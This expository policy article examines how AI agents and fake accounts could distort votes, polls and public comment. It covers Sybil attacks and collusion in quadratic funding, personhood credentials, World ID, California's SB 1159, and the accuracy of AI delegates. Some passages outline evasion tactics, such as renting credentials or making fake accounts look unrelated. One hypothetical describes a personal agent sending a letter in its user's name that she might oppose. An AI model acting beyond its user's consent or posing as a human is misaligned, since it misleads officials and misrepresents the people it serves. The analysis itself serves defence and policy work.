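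The formula applies when credits are money or tokens that people can move between accounts. If the organiser instead gives every account 100 free credits, the damage is greater, because 100 false accounts then have 10,000 credits and can buy 1,000 votes. Both versions need something outside the voting rule to establish which accounts belong to the same person. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) makes this point about a programme run by Optimism, a blockchain project. Voters in that programme could not split their tokens among extra wallets, so this attack was not a concern there.

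Real people can get part of the same advantage by cooperating. Suppose Ana cares only about project P, Ben cares only about project Q, and each has 100 credits. Voting separately, each buys ten votes for their own project. If each instead spends 50 credits on each project, P and Q both get √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes, which is √2 times as many. Larger groups gain more. An identity check can't prevent this, because Ana and Ben are different people.

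### Discounts for people who vote together

Quadratic funding applies a similar idea to donations. A sponsor adds money to each project's donations so that the project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual donations. If one person gives $100, the project receives (√100)², or $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it receives 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. One person with 100 false accounts can therefore get a project $10,000 by giving $1 from each account.

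*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) calls fraud and collusion the central weaknesses of quadratic funding. It recommends checking identities, auditing small groups that receive large sums, and fining cheats much more than they gained. Collusion can be as simple as two people backing each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each split a donation of c equally between their two projects. Each project then receives (2√(c/2))², or 2c, instead of the c it would get if each person funded only their own. Either person could gain more by taking the other's help and giving none, so these deals need some trust.

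One response is to pay less for agreement between people who often support the same things. The sponsor's payment is a sum over pairs of donors, where each pair adds 2√(a × b) if its members give a and b. In a version that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2019, the sponsor multiplies each pair's payment by

M / (M + s)

where s is the sum of √(a × b) over every project the two people both support, and M is an amount that sets how strict the discount is.

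In an example where M is $1, 100 donors each give $1 to a project. If they have no other projects in common, s is $1 for each pair and the discount is half, so the project receives $5,050. If the same 100 people each give $1 to each of nine projects, s is $9 for each pair and each project receives $1,090.

This discount reduces what a group of false accounts can earn by funding many projects together. It also penalises 100 neighbours who jointly support the local library, school and sports club, because their donations form the same pattern. They face a larger discount than 100 false accounts that back a single project and then disappear. A sponsor could make exceptions for known communities, but someone would then have to decide which ones are genuine. The 2018 paper describes a tension between building communities and deterring collusion, and calls collusion perhaps the scheme's greatest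 challenge.

Community Notes applies the same kind of discount, because its viewpoint term cancels support that comes from only one side. This also penalises accurate notes that one side rejects. In both schemes, an attacker can avoid the discount by making false accounts look unrelated. Agents with varied histories can look unrelated more easily than neighbours with shared interests can.

### How a personhood credential works

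Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check identity without collecting names in *Personhood credentials*. Their personhood credential works in three steps.

First, a person proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they exist, perhaps by appearing in person or showing an official document. AI agents cannot easily fake an appearance in an office, although they can fake almost anything a person does on a website. The person's phone then creates a secret number that never leaves the phone, and the issuer certifies the number without seeing it.

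Second, the issuer checks that this person doesn't already have a credential. Each issuer applies this limit separately, so if a website accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare records, one person could open three accounts there. This is still far fewer than the thousands a person can create with email addresses.

Third, the person uses the credential on a website. The phone combines the secret number with the site's name to produce a pseudonym, along with a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. A credential always produces the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account. It produces a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't match them, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

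A public agency could use a proof-of-personhood credential to accept one comment per person on each proposed rule without learning anyone's name. A pollster would know that no respondent had answered twice, but would still have to rely on respondents to report their age and region truthfully. The credential also would not make an opt-in panel representative.

### World ID

The best-known attempt to build a proof-of-personhood system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. People look into a device called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and face. World turns the pattern of the iris into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already enrolled.

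That comparison is more likely to go wrong as the system grows. If the codes of two different people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with 12 million codes has about a 1.2% chance of being wrongly turned away. With a billion people enrolled, the chance would be 63%. A worldwide system would therefore need a much lower error rate.

World said in spring 2025 that it had verified about 12 million people, or roughly one in 700 worldwide. Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026) reported that it raised the money in July 2026 to extend World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October that anyone in those countries could download the app, but still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human. Downloads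 are therefore a poor guide to the number of verified people. A poll that accepted only World ID would exclude nearly everyone, and most of the people it included would live near an Orb.

Data protection regulators have objected to how World collects biometric data. In March 2024, Spain's regulator ordered it to stop collecting data there after complaints that it had scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner concluded that collecting images of faces and irises was unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for scans because payment could undermine free consent.

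In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator ordered World to let people have their data deleted. Full deletion conflicts with World's design, because someone whose iris code had been completely erased could enrol again and get a second credential. World has tried to reduce the problem by splitting codes into encrypted parts held by separate organisations, but any system that guarantees one credential per person has to keep some record of who has already received one.

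### Four threats to the three designs

The table compares how well each design deals with four ways in which AI agents or their operators could distort a vote.

| Threat | Community Notes | Quadratic voting | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identities | Raises the cost | No protection without identity checks | Blocks most of them if the issuer is reliable |
| Rented credentials | Little protection if the accounts have genuine histories | No protection | Raises the cost |
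| A verified person's agent | No protection | No protection | No protection unless the agent identifies itself |
| Many real people relying on one model | May mistake shared advice for broad agreement | No protection | No protection |

Personhood credentials are the best defence against invented identities, and quadratic voting needs them or something similar. Community Notes can rely on phone numbers because fake accounts must also appear to disagree, and because X checks scores against raters it has chosen.

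Renting is harder to stop because each credential belongs to a real person who cooperates. If people will lend their credentials for $20 each, the 17 false respondents who could reverse a one-point lead in Westwood's example would cost $340, while a million false votes would cost $20 million. Credentials therefore protect a national vote much better than a poll or a comment docket. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new tools for banks include checks that a live person is present. An issuer can also demand a fresh face scan for each use, but the owner can provide the scan and then vote as instructed.

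Privacy protections make rented credentials harder to detect. If the same 100 credentials appeared together in every poll on one subject, an investigator would suspect a rental scheme. Unlinkable pseudonyms hide that pattern because each pollster sees a different set of pseudonyms. A single site can still look for the pattern among its own votes.

None of the three designs stops a verified person from using an agent, and identity checks on survey panels have the same limit. World's tools can also verify AI agents, and the company has outlined checks for agents that act for a person. An honest agent could use such a check to show whom it represents. An organiser could then count, label or reject its vote, but the check doesn't settle whether delegated votes should count.

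Many real people may also ask the same chatbot for advice before casting their own votes. In Community Notes, this could produce a false sign of quality. Suppose 40% of raters on each side would call a note helpful after thinking about it themselves. With μ + i_u at 0.35 and no penalty, the note's score is 0.05. If two-thirds of the raters on each side instead follow the advice of a chatbot that recommends the note, 80% on each side call it helpful and the score rises to 0.45. The software would record agreement between people who usually disagree, though most of that agreement came from the chatbot.

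X is particularly exposed to this. Its users often ask Grok, the company's chatbot, whether a post is true, and X uses those questions to choose posts for AI writers. The Community Writer then uses versions of Grok to draft notes. If a note contains a mistake and a rater asks Grok about it, Grok may repeat the mistake and appear to confirm the note. Li and colleagues suggested giving raters AI assistance in which one model criticises a note and another defends it. That would help more if the models came from different developers and made different mistakes.

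No weighting scheme can solve these last two problems. Weights depend on who holds an account and how its votes relate to other votes, and neither shows whether the holder made the decision. Discounting similar votes would reduce the influence of people who follow the same chatbot, but it would also reduce the influence of people who independently reached the same correct conclusion. It also could not recover what the chatbot's users would have said on their own.

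## California's SB 1159 and whether an agent's voice should count

A voting rule can limit how much an agent's vote counts, but someone still has to decide whether it should count at all. California decided this for its public agencies on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1159. Under the law, agencies don't have to hear or answer an AI system, but people may use AI to help them take part. The distinction is sensible, but the law gives officials little help in telling whether a stranger's email came from an AI system or from a person using one.

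### What the law covers

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill on 18 February, the day after the *Los Angeles Times* published its investigation of the South Coast emails. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven acts:

| Act | What it lets people do |
|---|---|
| California Public Records Act | Request records from state and local agencies |
| Legislative Open Records Act | Request the legislature's records |
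| Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act | Attend and address meetings of state bodies |
| Ralph M. Brown Act | Attend and address meetings of local bodies |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Comment on state regulations and take part in agency hearings |
| California Environmental Quality Act | Comment on environmental reviews of projects |
| California Coastal Act | Take part in planning for the coast |

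In these acts, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms now exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. Companies and associations still count as persons. The Public Records Act is oddly worded, because it includes corporations but excludes "other nonhuman entities". A court would probably let corporations keep their rights, since the act lists them by name.

People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, in their own dealings with an agency. The volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", a phrase the law does not define. A separate section bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted or appeared before a governmental agency. That section sets no penalty and names no one to enforce it.

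How the law applies to a campaign like the South Coast one depends mainly on consent. If 20,000 people each approve one AI-written email, each has taken part to an ordinary extent, so the volume limit doesn't affect the campaign. If a company has AI write emails in the names of people who never agreed, it breaks the law. If it forges the same emails using a template and a mailing list instead of AI, it doesn't break this law, though it may break others.

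### Amendments and votes

Cabaldon's original bill covered six acts, including the Political Reform Act, which regulates campaign finance and lobbying, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). In March, he agreed to amend each act separately and to add a statement that the bill did not imply that AI systems were persons under any other law. June amendments dropped the Political Reform Act, added the acts on legislative records and the coast, and allowed agencies to use AI detection tools.

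The most important changes to the bill followed a hearing on 23 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1159* (2026) that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was unclear. The committee wanted to target fraud and protect uses of AI that help people take part, especially people with disabilities. Cabaldon agreed to add the clause on people's own use of AI and the ban on false representation.

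Nobody voted against the bill in any recorded vote. It passed the Senate 38–0 on 4 May and the Assembly 74–0 on 13 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law without an urgency clause or a specified start date.

### The 2019 bot disclosure law

A California law in effect since 2019 bans people from using a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), the law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person.

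| | Bot disclosure law | SB 1159 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Online sales and elections | Dealings with public agencies |
| What it bans | Hiding that an account is a bot in order to deceive | Knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part |
| Effect of openly identifying the bot | The operator has not broken the law | The operator has not broken the law, but the agency can ignore the bot |

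The older law probably would not have covered the South Coast emails, because a board's vote on a regulation is not an election. It may also not cover an agent that sends a few messages from someone's everyday email account, because a person writes most of that account's messages.

Another bill, AB 410, would require bots to identify themselves before interacting with people and to answer truthfully when asked what they are. It was still before a Senate committee in April 2026. Such a rule could help an official who replied to a suspicious email, if the operator obeyed the law.

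### The case for excluding agents

Cabaldon's argument for exclusion is partly about effort. He told the Assembly committee that public participation is partly "designed for friction" and depends on not everybody taking part at once, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Someone who reads an agenda, writes a letter and waits two hours to speak shows officials that the issue matters to them, which a comment sent unprompted by an agent doesn't do.

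Officials also have limited time. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, said at an earlier hearing that his city clerk has ten days to respond to a records request and may have to involve the city attorney and several departments (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2026). The Senate privacy committee estimated that a motivated person might file dozens of requests in a year, while an agent could file thousands in an afternoon. If each took two hours to answer, 1,000 requests would occupy one employee for about a year.

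Supporters also worry that officials will misjudge what the public wants. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation which supports the bill, wrote that machine-generated comments could make support for or opposition to a policy look greater than it is. Micah Weinberg, a scholar at Carnegie California, makes a broader argument about democratic legitimacy. He thinks participation "has effectively been abolished" if any well-funded group can automate it at no extra cost. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, considers the bill's statement of principle important even if agencies struggle to enforce it.

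The legislature also reasoned, in the law's findings, that participation laws assume people who have consciousness, moral agency and judgment and who belong to the political community. This doesn't explain why corporations count, since they aren't conscious. But people run a corporation and can answer for what it tells an agency, so accountability is a better reason to exclude agents. Officials need to be able to question the person or organisation behind a comment that contains a false claim.

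Effort is also an unreliable measure of concern. A parent with two jobs may care more about a dangerous road than a retired neighbour who speaks at every meeting, and a lobbyist may attend only because a client is paying. Making participation difficult filters out bots, but also people with little time, poor English or a disability.

### The case for delegation

People who can afford it already hire others to speak for them. California's rulemaking law lets an interested person submit comments through a "duly authorized representative". An AI agent could offer some of the same help to someone who cannot pay a lawyer or spend a weekend reading an environmental report.

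The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed SB 1159, made a similar case for records requests. It argued that reporters and researchers may want AI to draft or file requests with many agencies at once, and pointed out that agencies are adopting AI to speed up their own work. The final law leaves some doubt about such projects, because sending the same request to 400 cities is ordinary journalism, but 400 requests in a day is not ordinary participation for most people. The clause protecting the use of AI also mentions only natural persons, so it doesn't explicitly protect a newspaper or charity.

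An agent is only partly comparable to a lawyer, who owes duties to clients and can lose their licence for betraying them. An agent may have to guess what its user thinks, whereas a translator passes on an opinion the client has expressed. The company that trained the agent may also have an interest in the decision, for example if a city is considering a data centre.

Cabaldon's side sees AI as a tool. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited federal patent guidance that compares AI systems to the laboratory equipment and software that human inventors use. The comparison fits an agent that polishes a letter or finds the right form, but it fits less well if the agent also chooses the position, because then the user may not hold the opinion in the letter.

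### How well a model predicts its user's vote

An agent represents its user accurately to the extent that it chooses what the user would have chosen. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They trained language models on some of each person's preferences about policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict that person's other preferences.

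The models predicted participants' choices correctly about 69% to 76% of the time. This was better than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics, so their predictions reflected something about people's individual views. The models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others.

Part of the difficulty is that people don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built a simulated version of each participant from a two-hour interview. The simulations matched participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the simulation gets 68% right.

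Uneven errors can change the result of a vote even when most of the individual predictions are correct. Suppose that 45% of an organisation's members support a proposal and 55% oppose it. Their agents vote correctly for 90% of the supporters but only 60% of the opponents. The share of votes in favour is then

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 62.5%

so the proposal passes easily, although the agents were right for 73.5% of members. If they had been right for 73.5% of members on each side, the proposal would have received about 48% and failed. An organisation that tests AI delegates should therefore check their accuracy separately for people with different views. The overall figure could hide exactly the kind of error that changes results.

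An agent could reduce these errors by asking its user about any vote it was unsure of. This would use some of the time delegation was meant to save, and it would work only if the agent could detect when it was likely to be wrong.

### Whether an AI system could deserve its own vote

A few philosophers have considered whether an AI system could deserve a say for its own sake, rather than as a person's representative. If a system could suffer, for instance, a decision about how companies may treat it would affect its interests. Nobody has established that any current system has such interests. California's legislature found that AI systems lack consciousness "regardless of their sophistication", but it can't know that this will be true of every future system.

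Even if an AI system had interests, those interests alone would not entitle it to vote. Young children have interests that governments must respect, but they cannot vote, and adults represent them. A guardian could represent an AI system in the same way, or the law could protect it directly, as animal welfare laws protect animals.

Giving AI systems equal votes would cause a problem that doesn't arise with children or animals. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that minds that can be copied would undermine the rule of one person, one vote. Suppose a city has 100,000 human voters and gives a vote to every AI system that meets some test of moral status. A company could train a qualifying system to want whatever the company wants and, if it could afford to run 100,001 copies, win every election.

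This resembles a Sybil attack, but the usual defence, a personhood credential, would fail. It stops one person from posing as many, whereas each of these 100,001 copies might really be a separate individual with its own experiences. The city could instead give all copies of a system a single vote to share, which would remove the incentive to make copies for votes. But copies that had lived different lives for years might disagree, and each would have almost no say. The company could also make small changes to each copy and claim that they were different systems.

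The city could limit copying or give AI systems a fixed share of council seats, but somebody would have to choose the limit or the share. A guardian who spoke for AI interests without adding votes would avoid most of these problems. The main difficulty would be choosing a guardian independent of the companies that make the systems.

### Planning objections in the UK

Objector is a British service that helps people oppose planning applications near their homes. It scans an application for possible grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It also writes letters, speeches for planning committees and videos to influence councillors. According to a *Guardian* article that the Assembly committee quoted, Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building into a mosque.

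Cabaldon told the committee that the service's developers wanted people to be able to automate their opposition to all housing projects with no effort. The *Guardian* describes something closer to assisted drafting, since users choose an application that upsets them. Cabaldon said that such a service may be annoying but isn't a problem to the extent that it amplifies a person's own voice. SB 1159 would allow the same use in California at ordinary volumes.

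A good objection from Objector could help a council by identifying a real breach of planning policy. Councils are supposed to decide on planning grounds, so a point doesn't become stronger because 50 residents make it. The repetition mainly creates extra reading. If each resident sends a five-page letter listing every possible ground, a planning officer has 250 pages to check. The service could reduce this work by combining matching objections into one document with 50 signatures.

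### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

Some blockchain projects let token holders vote on how to spend shared funds or change the software. In 2025, the Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote on their behalf. It hoped to address low turnout, a common problem in such projects.

The flooding argument is weak here because votes usually depend on how many tokens a member holds, so running 1,000 agents gives the member no more votes than running one. An organisation can also decide whether to allow delegates, and members who dislike them can leave more easily than residents can leave a city.

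Accuracy matters more, because a vote can release money that is difficult to get back. Higher turnout could also mislead people, because if agents' votes raise it from 10% to 80%, the number of members who have considered the proposal may not have changed. Organisations could publish agents' votes separately and wait a few days before carrying out a decision, so members have time to overrule their agents.

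### Personal agents and consent to each message

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through their users' own accounts, so a comment from one can come from a real resident's email address, with the correct name and postcode. If the agency replies with a confirmation link, an agent with access to the inbox can click it. This check would catch a forged email, but officials may not learn from it whether the resident has read the comment.

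Suppose a resident tells her agent in January to support better bus services. In June, the agent finds a plan to fund a new route by closing a library, and it sends the council a letter of support in her name. One letter is no more than a resident might normally send, and she did authorise the agent to support better buses, but she might strongly oppose this plan.

SB 1159 doesn't make clear whether such a letter is the resident's "own engagement". Cabaldon told senators that mass campaigns should still count if human beings do the work "at some point in that chain of command". Her instruction in January might meet that standard. But in June he expressed concern about agents that are "only loosely connected" to a person's objective and act without the person approving the task.

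How much consent an agency needs should depend on how it will use the message. A resident's general instruction to her AI agent is enough for a records request, because the answer doesn't depend on her opinion. It is also enough for an argument that officials can check, such as a claim that a traffic study contains a calculation error. If officials will treat a letter as evidence of what she thinks, she should approve the final text. If the letter describes her own experience, such as a crash she saw, she should also confirm that the account is true.

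A resident who reads the draft before approving it could notice a mistake, as Antell did when an advocacy site reversed her position on a media merger. Approval would also make it fairer to hold the resident responsible for the letter.

Agencies could ask whether a person wrote the comment, a person approved an AI draft, or an agent sent it under general instructions. Officials could then count each kind separately without rejecting any. This would give honest agents a way to avoid misleading anyone, though a dishonest agent could still answer falsely.

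### Telling agents from people

Senator Roger Niello supported the bill but asked how it would have prevented the campaigns that inspired it. Cabaldon replied that there was "nothing to enforce", because the bill only freed agencies from having to treat a bot as a human. The Assembly had not yet added the ban on false representation. Cabaldon acknowledged that agencies would still need a way to identify bots, and that this was harder with text than with video.

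The final law lets agencies use tools that meet the standards of California's AI Transparency Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that act requires large AI developers to offer tools that detect audio, images and video made by their own systems. Such a tool might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but it isn't designed for emails and written comments, which make up most of the cases the bill's supporters cited. It could also miss video from a small developer's system.

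Even a very accurate detector of automated text would leave problems. Cabaldon gave the example of a small town that receives 30,000 automated comments and three or four from real people. A detector that was right 99% of the time would let through about 300 of the automated comments, so residents would account for only about 1% of what remained. With 20,000 automated comments and 2,000 real ones, the same detector would let through about 200 automated comments and reject about 20 real ones.

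Cabaldon himself asked what should happen to a person whom an agency wrongly rejects. The final law does not require the agency to notify that person or offer an appeal. Another senator had asked whether ignoring a real person's comment could violate their First Amendment rights, but the law doesn't protect an agency that makes an honest mistake. An agency could avoid most of this risk by asking a suspected bot for confirmation before discarding its comment, though this would take time if the agency received a flood of comments.

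Checking who is human may also threaten anonymous speech. Oakland Privacy, a surveillance and privacy campaign group, pointed out that people in California are allowed to speak at local meetings under an alias and without giving an address. To identify bots accurately, officials might have to ask for information that the law lets people keep private. The group also feared that officials would dismiss unwelcome speech by telling speakers "you're not human, you're an AI". This fear is more reasonable because the final law gives officials no criteria for deciding whether a speaker is human.

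A personhood credential could protect anonymity while showing that a real person was behind an account. Cabaldon mentioned this kind of technology without endorsing it. However, the credential would not distinguish the resident with the pro-bus agent from someone who had written every word themselves.

Prosecutors may have trouble using the ban on false representation, because they would have to prove that somebody knowingly misused AI. That is easier to prove when a consulting firm has a client, a contract and sending records. In *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office blames special interests with "expensive bot armies", but a campaign can also be cheap. Gabriela Fasio of the Sierra Club told senators that one person can already flood an agency in minutes, without hiring a firm or leaving a paper trail.

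Both organisations that opposed the bill argued that agencies could already deal with excessive records requests by asking people to narrow them. This lets a clerk judge the amount of work without deciding whether a human wrote the request, and the same rule applies to a person who files a new request every morning. It works less well against someone who spreads requests across 100 email addresses, because each request may look reasonable on its own.
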